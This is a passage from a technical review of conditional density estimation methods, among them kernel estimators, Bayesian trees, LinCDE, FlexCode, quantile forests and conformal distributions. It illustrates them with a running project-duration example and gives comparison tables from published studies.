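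The bandwidth b_y sets the width of each bump, and so controls the trade-off between noise and lost detail described earlier. The bandwidth b_x sets how close in x a case must be to count, but it can also blur the density in y. Suppose the durations of projects with the same number of modules have a standard deviation of one week, and the mean duration rises by two weeks with each extra module. If b_x is one module and the kernel is bell-shaped, the estimate mixes projects with different means. Its standard deviation is then about √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 weeks, even if b_y is nearly zero.

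An analyst cannot choose b_y by minimising the ordinary log score on the training data. Every observation sits at the centre of its own bump, so shrinking b_y would improve the score without limit, as happens when a mixture component collapses. Holmes and colleagues therefore leave out each case when they compute the density at its outcome. Even this can fail with rounded data, because if every recorded duration occurs at least twice, each left-out project still has another bump centred on its duration.

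The number of calculations in this search is proportional to n², compared with n³ for the equivalent search using squared error. Holmes and colleagues made the n² search up to 3.8 million times faster by processing similar pairs of cases in groups. Earlier applications had used only one covariate and at most about 1,000 observations.

#### Many covariates

Faster computation does not solve the main problem, which is that few past cases are close to x in every covariate. Suppose the firm has 1,000 projects whose covariates are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, and it uses the projects within 10% of each covariate's range on either side of x. Away from the edges, it would find an average of about 200 neighbours if there is one covariate, 8 if there are three and 0.3 if there are five. With ten covariates, the window would have to cover 79% of each range to include 100 projects,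 so the forecast would hardly depend on x.

*Non-parametric estimation of conditional densities* (2016) argues that this curse of dimensionality is a bigger problem than computing bandwidths, because no algorithm removes it. Mitigating it requires an assumption about how the outcome depends on the covariates.

One possible assumption is that only a few covariates matter. Nguyen (2018), in *Nonparametric method for sparse conditional density estimation in moderately large dimensions*, chooses a separate bandwidth for each covariate at each point, so that irrelevant covariates can have wide bandwidths. It is harder to benefit from irrelevant covariates when dividing an estimate of the joint density by a separate estimate of the density of x. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (2021) points out that a covariate with no effect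 on the outcome can still affect both densities. Its effect cancels in the exact ratio but may remain when the two densities are estimated separately.

Another approach assumes that the distribution depends on x only through one weighted sum of the covariates. Chin, Jou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation*, note that this assumption reduces the problem to one dimension but can be wrong. For the firm, the supplier's record changes the chance of a delay and the project's size changes how long each scenario takes, so a single sum could not capture both effects.

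Dalmasso and colleagues use a random forest to weight past cases by how often they fall in the same leaf, or final group, of a tree as the new case. They then place a kernel with that weight on each past outcome. Ordinary regression trees choose splits that reduce squared error, so they can miss a covariate that changes the number of peaks in the density but not the mean. Dalmasso and colleagues instead choose splits that reduce the CDE loss, which can detect such changes.

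### Gaussian processes and Bayesian trees

Bayesian methods put a prior distribution on the density and update it with the data. Li, Linero and Murray (2020), in *Adaptive Conditional Distribution Estimation with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, start from a simple base density f₀, such as a normal regression, and reshape it:

f(y|x) = f₀(y|x) G(r(y, x)) / ∫ f₀(t|x) G(r(t, x)) dt

Here G is an increasing function with positive values, such as the logistic curve. The density rises relative to the base where r is high and falls where r is low, and it equals the base if r is constant. For the project, r would have to be high near 10 and 20 weeks and very low near 14.

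A Gaussian process is a prior for smooth functions, so it is a natural choice for r. Li and colleagues call its theoretical properties elegant but note two practical difficulties. The integral has no simple formula, and the computation must store and invert a matrix with one row and one column per observation. With 20,000 observations, that matrix has 400 million entries.

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) instead represent r as a sum of many small trees. Ordinary trees would make the density jump in both y and x, so Li and colleagues replace the trees' dependence on y with smooth cosine waves and use soft trees for x. A soft tree divides each case between the two sides of a split instead of sending it entirely to one. With a split at 0.5 and a softness of 0.1, a case at 0.55 counts 62% towards the right and 38% towards the left.

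The cosine waves also keep the covariates from dropping out of the model. If G is exponential and r is the sum of a function of y and a function of x, the function of x contributes the same factor to the numerator and the integral, so it cancels. The covariates can change the density's shape only if they interact with y, so each of the model's trees multiplies a cosine wave in y.

*Density Regression with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2021) uses BART for the components of a conditional density and applies the method to data from education and economics. The two BART versions that Izbicki and Rodrigues tested are less flexible because they assume a normal distribution and estimate its mean and, in one case, its variance.

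### Smoothness in y and smoothness in x

A plot of f(y|x) for one project shows only whether the density is smooth in y. To check smoothness in x, the firm has to vary a covariate gradually and see how the whole curve changes.

| Estimator | As y changes | As x changes |
|---|---|---|
| GAMLSS with a normal family and smooth terms | smooth | smooth |
| NGBoost with a normal family and ordinary trees | smooth | jumps |
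| Mixture density network with smooth activation functions | smooth | smooth |
| Kernel estimator with bell-shaped kernels | smooth | smooth |
| Equal-weight nearest neighbours with a bell-shaped kernel in y | smooth | jumps |
| BART with cosine waves and soft trees | smooth | smooth |

NGBoost's forecasts jump as the covariates change because its trees divide the covariates into boxes and give every case in a box the same adjustment. If a tree splits at 500 hours of planned work, projects planned at 499 and 501 hours can have noticeably different forecasts, although both forecasts are smooth bell curves. Projects planned at 501 and 519 hours have identical forecasts if no tree splits between them and their other covariates are the same. Using many trees with small steps usually makes the jumps smaller and more numerous, but does not remove them.

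This matters if the firm wants to know how one extra hour of work affects the risk of delay. The model's estimated effect is zero almost everywhere, with sudden changes at the splits. In a forecast for a single project, a small jump may matter little next to the other errors, and boosted trees can still be accurate on average.

The true distribution of y sometimes jumps as x changes. If the supplier gives priority to orders above €100,000, the chance that parts arrive on time may rise from 60% to 90% at exactly that value. A tree can reproduce this jump by splitting there. A kernel estimator with a wide b_x would give a density that is smooth in both y and x, but its estimated chance would be nearly the same just below and just above the limit, about 75%, which is too high below the limit and too low above it.

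## Lindsey's method and other series estimators

Li and colleagues' Bayesian trees reshape a simple base density with cosine waves in y. Series estimators similarly build a density from a weighted sum of a few smooth functions, with weights fitted to the data. Some put the sum in an exponent, which keeps the density positive but makes it harder to fit. Others use the sum itself as the density, which is easy to fit but can be negative.

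### A density with a sum in its exponent

Gao and Hastie base their estimator, LinCDE, on the family

f(y) = κ(y) exp(z(y)ᵀβ + β₀)

Here κ is a fixed starting density, z(y) is a list of k smooth functions, β holds one coefficient for each function, and β₀ is a constant. If κ is the standard normal density and z(y) = (y, y²), the family contains every normal distribution. For more flexibility, Gao and Hastie use cubic splines, which are made of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at a set of points. With ten of these splines, the density can be skewed and have several peaks.

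An exponential is always positive, so f can't be negative for any β. The density is also as smooth as the functions it is built from. Cubic splines have a continuous second derivative, so with a normal κ the density has a continuous slope even if the sample is tiny.

The difficulty is that the area under f must be 1, which requires

β₀ = −ln ∫ κ(y) exp(z(y)ᵀβ) dy

This integral has a simple formula when z(y) = (y, y²), but generally not when z(y) is a spline basis. Its value changes with every trial value of β and, if the forecast depends on covariates, with every x.

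Logspline models, which Kooperberg and Stone developed in the early 1990s, also represent the log density with splines. The conditional version multiplies splines in the outcome y by splines in the covariates. Ten functions for the outcome and five for each of three covariates give 10 × 5³ = 1,250 products. Gao and Hastie object that such models usually treat all covariates alike, so they lose power when most covariates are irrelevant.

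### Lindsey's method

J. K. Lindsey published a way around the integral in 1974. The goal is to maximise the average log density of the observations while keeping the area at 1. Subtracting the area from the average log density turns this into a problem without a constraint:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ln κ(yᵢ) + z(yᵢ)ᵀβ + β₀] − ∫ κ(y) exp(z(y)ᵀβ + β₀) dy

The derivative with respect to β₀ is 1 minus the area, so the area must be 1 at the maximum. Lindsey's method then replaces the integral with a sum:

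1. Divide the range of outcomes into B bins of width Δ, with midpoints y_b, and count the observations n_b in each bin.
2. Treat each observation as if it were at its bin's midpoint, and approximate the integral by adding up height times width.
3. Let μ_b = nΔ κ(y_b) exp(z(y_b)ᵀβ + β₀), which is the number of observations the density predicts for bin b.

Multiplied by n, and apart from a constant, the expression to maximise is now

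Σ_b (n_b ln μ_b − μ_b)

This is the log-likelihood of a Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, so ordinary statistical software can fit it. The counts are the outcomes, the spline functions at the midpoints are the predictors, and ln κ(y_b) enters with a fixed coefficient of 1. The intercept absorbs β₀.

If the firm had 1,000 projects like the running example and used half-week bins from 0 to 40 weeks, it would have 80 counts. The bin at 10 weeks would hold about 120 projects, and the bin at 14 weeks would usually hold none or one. A histogram with bins this narrow would be jagged. A Poisson regression with ten spline functions would be smoother because it estimates only 11 numbers from the 80 counts, too few to fit the noise in every bin. Using more bins therefore makes the approximation more accurate without making the curve rougher, though it takes more computation.

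Each function in z has the same average under the fitted density as in the sample, which follows from setting the derivative with respect to β to zero. With z(y) = (y, y²), the fitted density has the same mean and variance as the sample.

#### A penalty that favours the normal curve

Ten spline functions can still overfit a small sample. Writing g(y) for the exponent z(y)ᵀβ + β₀, Gao and Hastie therefore add a penalty proportional to

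∫ (g‴(y))² dy

The third derivative of g is zero everywhere only if g is quadratic. If κ is normal, the penalty is therefore zero for normal densities and shrinks all other densities towards them. Gao and Hastie rewrite the spline functions so that the penalty becomes a weighted sum of squared coefficients, with zero weight on the linear and quadratic parts and larger weights on wavier functions.

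An extremely strong penalty would turn the project's forecast into a single bell curve with the same mean and variance, whereas too wide a kernel bandwidth would also increase the variance. Validation data determine the strength of LinCDE's penalty.

### LinCDE trees and boosting

To include covariates, LinCDE lets the coefficients depend on x:

f(y|x) = κ(y) exp(z(y)ᵀβ(x) − ψ(β(x)))

The term ψ is the logarithm of the normalising integral. A LinCDE tree groups the cases by their covariates and applies Lindsey's method within each group.

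Fitting two densities for every possible split would take too long. The tree instead approximates the improvement in log-likelihood per case by

(n_L n_R / 2n²) (z̄_L − z̄_R)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z̄_L − z̄_R)

Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the two sides of the split, n is their total, and z̄_L and z̄_R are the averages of the functions in z on each side. V is the covariance matrix of these functions under the current fit, plus a term for the penalty. The best split makes the averages differ most relative to their variability, without leaving too few cases on either side.

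If z(y) = y, this gives an ordinary regression tree, which detects only differences in the mean. With spline functions for z, the tree can also detect differences in shape. Suppose one group of projects follows the two-peaked distribution and another follows the bell curve with the same mean and variance. Only 0.3% of the first group finish between weeks 13 and 15, compared with 15% of the second, so a spline function that is high near week 14 has very different averages in the two groups.

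LinCDE boosting adds many shallow trees, each of which changes the coefficients slightly:

β_{t+1}(x) = β_t(x) + γ_t(x)

Adding to the exponent multiplies the density. For example, to turn the original supplier's forecast into the better supplier's, the trees must raise the exponent by ln 1.5 = 0.41 near 10 weeks and lower it by ln 4 = 1.39 near 20 weeks. The exponent remains a combination of the same k functions of y however many trees the model adds, so the density stays smooth in y, although it jumps when a covariate crosses a split.

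Boosting complicates the fit because cases in the same group can start from different densities, so a single normalising constant no longer works for all of them. LinCDE fits a Poisson regression to the group's counts, starting from the average of the current forecasts, then rescales each case's density to an area of 1, and repeats both steps until the changes are negligible. Gao and Hastie decided against a random forest because it needs deep trees, whose final groups would have too few observations to estimate a density.

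They also prove a bound on how closely this family can approximate a smooth density. If the log density has s derivatives and meets certain bounds, the expected loss in log score from using k splines is at most a constant times 1/k^(2s). For s = 2, doubling the number of splines cuts the bound by a factor of 16. The bound applies to the best member of the family, not the one a limited sample would select.

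#### Transforming and centring the outcome

A few extreme outcomes can stretch the range so much that most bins are nearly empty. In one of Gao and Hastie's examples, with 100 heavy-tailed observations and 20 bins, the estimate was too flat near zero, where most of the outcomes were. Taking logarithms of the outcomes before binning corrected this without worsening the fit in the tail.

LinCDE can also have trouble when the location of the outcomes varies widely with x, because the splines must cover the whole range and only a few of them describe the shape at any one place. Gao and Hastie simulated a distribution with two peaks one unit apart whose centre moved by up to six units. With ten splines, LinCDE missed the two peaks. Using more splines risks overfitting and slows the search for splits.

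The proposed solution is to estimate the mean for each x with another method, such as a random forest, subtract it, and apply LinCDE to the residuals. This recovered both peaks in the simulation, but the published comparison subtracted the true means, which are unknown in practice.

Centring helps when the whole distribution moves with x, but it can make estimation harder when only the scenario probabilities change. Both suppliers have peaks at 10 and 20 weeks, but the original supplier's mean is 14 and the better supplier's is 11. Centring therefore moves the peaks to −4 and 6 for the original supplier and to −1 and 9 for the better one, and LinCDE has to learn the difference.

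### The original tests of LinCDE

Gao and Hastie's simulations used 1,000 training cases with 20 covariates, of which only two or three mattered. The outcome followed a normal distribution in one simulation, and in the other it followed either a normal distribution or a mixture of two normals, depending on a covariate. Gao and Hastie took the gap in log-likelihood between a single normal curve for all cases and the true density, and measured how much of it each method closed. LinCDE closed 60% to 80% of the gap, more than either quantile regression forests or distribution boosting, two tree-based methods that estimate quantiles.

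However, Gao and Hastie had to convert the other two methods' estimated CDFs to densities for the comparison. They split the outcome's range into bins and divided each CDF's rise across a bin by the bin's width. Both methods did better with 20 bins than with 50, because narrower bins made their densities noisier, while the number of bins hardly affected LinCDE's results. Part of the gap may therefore come from the conversion, and smoothing the converted densities might have reduced it. But LinCDE also had the smallest errors in the CDF, which does not require taking a slope, so the conversion probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The simulations may also have given LinCDE an advantage because they used normal curves, the shape that its penalty favours.

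The results on real data show a similar pattern. Lower is better for both scores, and QRF stands for quantile regression forests.

| Data | Log score: LinCDE | Distribution boosting | QRF | Median pinball loss: LinCDE | Distribution boosting | QRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful eruptions | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Height, ages 14–40 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 3.30 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
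| Height, ages 14–17 | 3.61 | 4.21 | 3.93 | 3.79 | 4.90 | 3.87 |
| Bone density change | −1.89 | −1.49 | −1.67 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

LinCDE had the best log score on all four datasets. On Old Faithful, its lead of 0.12 over distribution boosting means it typically gave the observed eruption about 13% more density. The two methods had nearly equal pinball losses at all five quantile levels tested. A bumpy conversion of distribution boosting's output to a density could explain both results, since ripples of 50% in the project's density worsened the expected log score by 0.14 but barely changed the CRPS. These results support using LinCDE to estimate a density, but give much less reason to prefer it for estimating a few quantiles.

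Gao and Hastie report that LinCDE uses the same amount of smoothing for every x, so in the second simulation it added unnecessary curves to the normal densities and made the two-peaked ones too flat.

### FlexCode

Izbicki and Lee (2017), in *Converting High-Dimensional Regression to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation*, avoid the normalising integral by leaving out the exponential. Their estimator, FlexCode, represents the density itself as a sum:

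f(y|x) = Σⱼ βⱼ(x) φⱼ(y)

The functions φⱼ are orthonormal, meaning that the integral of φⱼφₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Cosine waves are a common choice. To find one coefficient, multiply both sides by φⱼ(y) and integrate over y. All terms on the right vanish except βⱼ(x), so

βⱼ(x) = ∫ φⱼ(y) f(y|x) dy = E[φⱼ(Y)|x]

Each coefficient is therefore the mean of a transformed outcome given x, which any ordinary regression method can estimate. FlexCode works as follows:

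1. Calculate φⱼ(yᵢ) for every past case.
2. Regress these values on the covariates to estimate βⱼ(x), and repeat for each function.
3. Add up the first J terms, choosing the J with the lowest CDE loss on held-out data.

Lindsey's method also uses the averages of smooth functions, but it has to search for an exponent that reproduces them, while FlexCode uses the averages directly. If the smooth functions are a constant and cosine waves, the area under FlexCode's density is automatically 1 because every wave integrates to zero.

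FlexCode suits the firm's problem in one respect, because if only the probability of punctual parts depends on x, every coefficient is a linear function of that probability. The user can also choose a regression method that suits the covariates. To predict where people posted tweets, Izbicki and Lee used about 500 covariates describing the text and a regression method that ignores irrelevant ones. For a tweet that mentioned Long Beach, the density had separate regions in California and Connecticut, which both have a place with that name.

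Dalmasso and colleagues describe a version called DeepCDE, in which one neural network learns all the coefficients together. They estimate that it can handle about 100 million training cases on an ordinary computer, compared with about a million for FlexCode.

#### Negative values and false waves

A sum of waves can fall below zero. Suppose the firm represents the project's density between 0 and 40 weeks by a constant and the first 15 cosine waves, using the exact coefficients. The sum is −0.025 per week at 14 weeks, where the true density is 0.001. It is −0.008 at 30 weeks and +0.008 at 32, where the true density is practically zero. The narrow peak at 10 weeks requires faster waves, and without them the slower ones do not cancel out away from the peak.

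With 30 waves, the value at 14 weeks is about 0.002, which is much closer. But in practice the firm has to estimate the coefficients, and each additional wave adds noise. Choosing J therefore means balancing the waves caused by missing terms against those caused by estimation error.

The usual repair is to replace negative values with zero and divide by the remaining area. *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) describes the same two steps for a different estimator. The repaired curve is a valid density, but it has a corner wherever the original curve crossed zero, and false peaks such as the one at 32 weeks remain. FlexCode removes these in a separate step.

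Replacing negative values with zero also creates a problem for the log score. In the example, the forecast would give a density of zero to a project that took 14 weeks, so its penalty would be infinite. Mixing in a small amount of a positive density, such as Metaculus's uniform layer, avoids this. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026) adds a similar component in its theory for true densities that can be zero.

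### condensité

FlexCode needs a regression for every wave. Reisach, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Conditional Density Estimation Into a Single Nonparametric Regression Task*, propose a method called condensité that needs only one. It treats a possible outcome y′ as another input, alongside x, and trains the regression to predict the density there:

1. For each past case, draw M random values y′ from the outcome's range.
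2. At each y′, calculate the height of a narrow bell curve centred on the actual outcome yᵢ.
3. Regress these heights on x and y′ together.
4. For a new x, predict the height at many values of y′, replace negative predictions with zero and rescale the area to 1.

Reisach and colleagues call the random values auxiliary samples. They typically use M = 100 and a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1% of the outcome's range, or 0.4 weeks for durations between 0 and 40 weeks. A past project that took 10 weeks would give a height of about 0.88 per week at y′ = 10.2 and practically zero at y′ = 14. With 1,000 projects, the regression would have 100,000 rows.

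The method works because the average height at y′, given x, is

E[K(Y − y′)|x] = ∫ K(t − y′) f(t|x) dt

where K is the bell curve. This is the true density blurred by K, so a narrower bell curve brings the target closer to the truth. But it also makes most of the heights nearly zero, and Reisach and colleagues found that narrower curves needed more auxiliary samples to work well.

The target is smooth, but the estimate is only as smooth as the regression model. A neural network with smooth activation functions gives a density that is smooth in y before the repair in step 4. Boosted trees with a constant in each leaf give a density with many small steps, because y′ is one of the variables they split on.

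### Tests of LinCDE since 2021

Reisach and colleagues compared condensité with LinCDE, FlexCode and other methods. On all three simulated problems with 10,000 training cases, LinCDE had a lower CDE loss than condensité or FlexCode, and its curves were among the smoothest. The results were different on real data. The next table gives the CDE loss (lower is better) for predicting personal income in a US survey and plant biomass in satellite images of northern Australia.

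| Method | Income | Biomass, training region | Biomass, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| condensité with a neural network | −0.041 | −0.92 | −2.12 |
| FlexCode | −0.039 | −0.89 | −2.27 |
| LinCDE | −0.030 | −0.83 | −1.52 |

On the income data, FlexCode with 31 cosine functions followed the general shape of the densities but added pronounced false bumps. LinCDE gave smooth estimates but could not reproduce highly concentrated densities, such as that of income among people with 12 years of education. FlexCode still had the lower loss, so the smoother estimates were less accurate here.

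The biomass comparison is less fair to LinCDE. The versions of condensité and FlexCode in the table were trained directly on the images, while LinCDE received features from a network trained to predict a single value. Those features may have left out information about the rest of the distribution.

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees*, tested ten methods on 14 datasets using the log score. LinCDE had an average rank of 4.5, behind a mixture density network at 2.6 and a normalizing flow at 3.2. It beat both neural networks on only two datasets, each with fewer than 400 rows. Yang and van Leeuwen's method, a single tree with a histogram in each leaf, had an average rank of 4.0. It beat LinCDE on seven datasets, lost on six and tied on one, even though its densities are made of steps. Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that using histograms may compensate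 for having only one tree, because histograms assume less about the density's shape.

In *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*, Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026) compared LinCDE with three other methods on ten medical datasets. LinCDE had the lowest CRPS on two of them, and their own method, which estimates many quantiles with shared trees, had the lowest on five. On the largest dataset, about Parkinson's disease, LinCDE's CRPS was three times as high as theirs. This study and Reisach and colleagues' kept most of LinCDE's default settings, whereas Gao and Hastie tuned it for each dataset, so the settings may account for some of LinCDE's weaker results.

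The CRPS is a weak measure of a density's quality, but Chapelle and colleagues also measured the squared error of the density itself, in simulations with only 100 training cases. Their method joins the estimated quantiles with straight lines on the CDF, which gives a stepped density. It then smooths the steps with a kernel whose bandwidth minimises the log score in cross-validation, so the final density has a continuous slope. When most covariates were irrelevant, this method and LinCDE both did better than FlexCode and a random forest method. When all covariates mattered equally, the quantile-based method and the random forest did better than LinCDE. A density taken from quantiles can therefore be smooth and as accurate as LinCDE's, provided the conversion includes a well-chosen amount of smoothing.

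## Estimators that return steps, bins or samples

LinCDE and FlexCode build a density from smooth functions. Many other estimators return a CDF made of steps, a long list of quantiles, a histogram or a set of random draws. An analyst can turn any of these into a smooth density, but has to choose how much to smooth, and the right amount depends on how the estimator works.

### Forests that weight past outcomes

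In an ordinary random forest, each tree predicts the mean outcome of the past cases in the same leaf as the new case. Quantile regression forests, which Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, keep all the outcomes instead of only their mean. With T trees, past case i has the weight

wᵢ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ 1{xᵢ shares a leaf with x in tree t} / (number of cases in that leaf)

The weights sum to 1, and the estimated CDF is the total weight of the outcomes up to y:

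F̂(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) 1{yᵢ ≤ y}

Suppose the firm has only five past projects and the forest has two trees. In one tree, the new project shares a leaf with the projects that took 10 and 20 weeks, so each gets a weight of 1/2. In the other tree, all five projects are in the same leaf and get 1/5 each. Averaging the two trees gives:

| Past duration, weeks | 9 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
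| Weight | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| CDF from this duration on | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The forecast gives a 55% chance of finishing within 14 weeks, a median of 11 weeks and a 90th percentile of 20. But the CDF is flat between past durations and jumps at each one, so the implied density consists of five point masses. It is zero at 10.5 weeks, even though 45% of the probability is at 10 and 11. More data would give more and smaller masses, but never a continuous density. The forecast also gives no probability to durations longer than that of the longest past project.

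To get a density, the analyst can replace each mass with a bump of the same weight, as Dalmasso and colleagues do with their forest. The bandwidth should depend on the effective number of outcomes, 1/Σwᵢ², which is 3.6 for the five projects. If a forest trained on 1,000 projects effectively uses 50 of them for a forecast, a rule that scales the bandwidth as n^(−1/5) would make it about 45% too narrow with n = 1,000.

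Distributional random forests, which Domagoj Ćevid and colleagues published in 2022, use the same kind of weights but choose their splits by comparing whole distributions. The criterion is the maximum mean discrepancy between the outcomes on the two sides of a split:

MMD² = E k(Y₁, Y₁′) + E k(Y₂, Y₂′) − 2 E k(Y₁, Y₂)

Here Y₁ and Y₁′ are independent outcomes from one side of the split, Y₂ and Y₂′ are from the other, and k measures similarity, with high values for outcomes close together and low values for distant ones. With a suitable k, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. These splits, like LinCDE's, can therefore detect differences in shape as well as in the mean. To get a density from this method, Chapelle and colleagues smoothed the steps with a bell-shaped kernel. They chose its bandwidth by the log score, scoring each case only with trees that had not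 used it in training.

### Step functions with guarantees

#### Isotonic distributional regression

Alexander Henzi, Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting published isotonic distributional regression in 2021. It assumes that the chance of finishing by any given date moves in only one direction as a covariate increases. For example, a larger project should never be more likely than a smaller one to finish within 11 weeks.

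Suppose five projects, from smallest to largest, took 9, 12, 10, 20 and 19 weeks. Coding each project as 1 if it finished within 11 weeks and 0 if it didn't gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and estimates the chances as 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. It repeats this at every threshold.

The method has no bandwidth or other setting to tune. On the training data, it has the lowest average CRPS of all forecasts that respect the ordering, and it is threshold-calibrated because each estimated probability is the observed proportion in a group. These guarantees do not extend to new data, and they apply to the CDF, which is still a step function. Chin and colleagues mention a version for several covariates that first combines them into a single index.

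#### Distribution boosting

Jerome Friedman's distribution boosting (2020) starts with a simple forecast for every case and repeatedly corrects it. Each step uses a tree to find groups of cases whose outcomes differ most from the forecast distribution, then maps the forecast's quantiles onto the observed ones. If the starting forecast for the original supplier's projects is the bell curve with mean 14 and standard deviation 5.1, the full correction moves its 10th percentile from 7.4 weeks to 9.0 and its median from 14 to 11.

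The result is a transformed set of quantiles or draws, so estimating a density from it requires binning or kernel smoothing. The method has no finite-sample guarantee of calibration, but the analyst can run the same kind of tree on new data to search for groups where the forecast is still wrong.

#### Conformal predictive distributions

A simple conformal predictive distribution adds past errors to a point forecast. The firm trains a model on some of its projects, records the model's errors on n others, and adds each error to the forecast for the new project. The CDF rises by 1/(n + 1) at each resulting value, and the remaining 1/(n + 1) lies beyond the two ends. If the cases are exchangeable and the firm breaks ties at random, the PIT is exactly uniform for any sample size and any model, however poor.

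The guarantee is an average over cases, and it allows badly wrong shapes. Suppose half of the projects use each supplier and the model predicts the correct means, 14 and 11 weeks. The errors for the original supplier cluster around −4 and +6, and those for the better supplier around −1 and +9. If the firm pools them, the forecast for the original supplier has these clusters:

| Centre of cluster, weeks | 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |
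|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| True probability | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The largest cluster is in the valley between the true peaks, and kernel smoothing would turn it into a smooth false peak. The firm could avoid this by collecting errors separately for each supplier, but with many covariates it would have few errors for each combination of their values.

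### Parallel gradient boosting

Estimating many quantiles with ordinary boosted trees is slow because every step needs a separate tree for each quantile level. Chapelle and colleagues' parallel gradient boosting needs only one tree per step:

1. Start each quantile level at the corresponding quantile of all past outcomes.
2. Pick one level u at random. For each case, record u if the outcome is above the current prediction at that level and u − 1 if it is below.
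3. Fit one small tree to these values.
4. In each leaf, find the best adjustment for every quantile level, and move each prediction a small part of the way.
5. Repeat from step 2.

All quantile levels therefore share the same groups of cases, but their estimates can move by different amounts. On the baseball salary data, the method was about as accurate as XGBoost. XGBoost took more than 50 times as long to train for 128 quantiles as for one, while the new method took little longer for several dozen quantiles than for one. Sharing the trees may also reduce crossing. In a simulated example with 20 levels, none of the new method's quantile curves crossed, but more than half of XGBoost's did.

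#### From its quantiles to a density

The number of quantile levels is the larger of 20 and 2√n, so 1,000 projects give 63 levels. The method repairs any crossings with isotonic regression and joins the quantiles with straight lines on the CDF. It then cuts off the probability beyond the outermost quantiles, 1/64 at each end in this example, and rescales the rest.

Without covariates, each step of the resulting density would represent about 16 projects and have a random error of about 25%. The method smooths the density with a Laplace kernel, a pointed bump with exponential tails. This reduces the noise and restores some probability at both ends, but the smoothed distribution no longer has exactly the quantiles that the trees estimated.

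One bandwidth serves every x and every part of the density, as in an ordinary kernel estimator.

#### What the experiments found

In a simulation with 2,000 cases and 15 covariates, one covariate set the mean of the outcome, another affected only its spread, and the rest had no effect. Chapelle and colleagues removed each covariate in turn to see how much the estimated densities changed. Parallel gradient boosting clearly separated the spread covariate from the irrelevant ones, but distributional random forests did not. Splits that can in principle detect differences in spread may still miss them in a limited sample.

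On eight of the ten medical datasets, parallel gradient boosting had a lower CRPS than distributional random forests. On the other two, the forests' CRPS was lower by no more than 0.005, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Boosting's largest gains were on the prostate data (0.400 against 0.561) and the obstetrics data (0.174 against 0.247).

The Parkinson's result (0.055 against 0.075) is harder to interpret because the data consist of 5,875 voice recordings from only 42 people. A random split puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets, so a flexible method can do well by recognising the speaker, which would not help with a new patient.

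The method's convergence proof assumes a smooth loss, but the pinball loss has a corner, so the evidence that the method works for quantiles comes from experiments.

### TabICLv2 and its 999 quantiles

*TabICLv2* describes a pretrained model that predicts 999 quantiles, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999, and averages them to get a point forecast. Its developers chose quantiles because these point forecasts had a lower root mean squared error in preliminary tests than those from a network trained on squared error or from the bins that TabPFNv2 used, not because quantiles gave better densities.

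The model's predicted quantiles rarely cross, so the software repairs any crossings by sorting, which is faster on a graphics processor than isotonic regression. The software estimates the scale of the exponential tails from the outermost 20 quantiles on each side.

With so many levels, the steps in the density are very narrow, and their heights are sensitive to small errors in the quantiles. At 10 weeks, the project's true density is 0.239 per week, so neighbouring quantiles should be 0.001 / 0.239 = 0.0042 weeks apart, or 42 minutes. An error of 21 minutes is negligible in a single quantile, but if it makes the gap 21 minutes too small, the estimated density there doubles. A smooth density therefore requires either nearly equal errors at neighbouring levels or smoothing afterwards.

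*TabICLv2* reports that the estimated densities closely match the true ones on four artificial datasets. The datasets have normal noise with constant spread, normal noise with changing spread, a sudden jump in the mean, and heavy tails. In all four, the true density has only one peak for any given x, so these tests do not show whether the model can recover a density with two peaks. Two other pretrained models, ExaOneTabular and Nori, also predict quantiles, according to Landsgesell and colleagues.

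### Classifiers over bins

Another approach divides the outcome's range into bins and trains a classifier to predict which bin the outcome will fall in. If bin k has width Δₖ and the classifier gives it probability pₖ(x), the density inside it is pₖ(x)/Δₖ. The log score of this histogram is

−ln(pₖ/Δₖ) = −ln pₖ + ln Δₖ

The bin widths do not depend on the classifier, so minimising the usual classification loss, −ln pₖ, also minimises the log score of the histogram.

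#### Why neighbouring bins can disagree

The classification loss ignores the order of the bins. If a project takes 10.2 weeks, a forecast that puts its probability in the next bin scores no better than one that puts it 20 weeks away. So if few past projects happened to fall in one half-week bin, a classifier can give that bin a probability of 3% and the bins on either side 12% each.

In *Conditional Density Estimation with Class Probability Estimators*, Frank and Bouckaert train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each bin boundary to make use of the bins' order. This is distribution regression with the bin boundaries as thresholds. It makes the bins consistent with each other, but the histogram is still not smooth.

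They also tested a way to smooth it. If bin c contains n_c of the n past outcomes, each of those outcomes gets the weight

w(yᵢ|x) = n p_c(x) / n_c

A kernel estimator or a normal curve fitted to the weighted outcomes gives a smooth density. In an artificial example with 2,000 cases and 20 bins, at a point where the true density had two peaks, the histogram showed a false third peak and the kernel estimate showed only the two. Where the true density had a single peak, the normal curve was the most accurate, and the histogram and kernel estimate both overfitted.

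The next table shows some of their results with random forests on real data. Higher gains are better, and a gain of 1 means the forecast typically gave the outcome twice the density that a kernel estimate without covariates did.

| Data | Bins | Histogram | Kernel | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 10 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Car fuel economy | 20 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Car prices | 10 | 1.10 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
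| Car prices | 20 | 0.43 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
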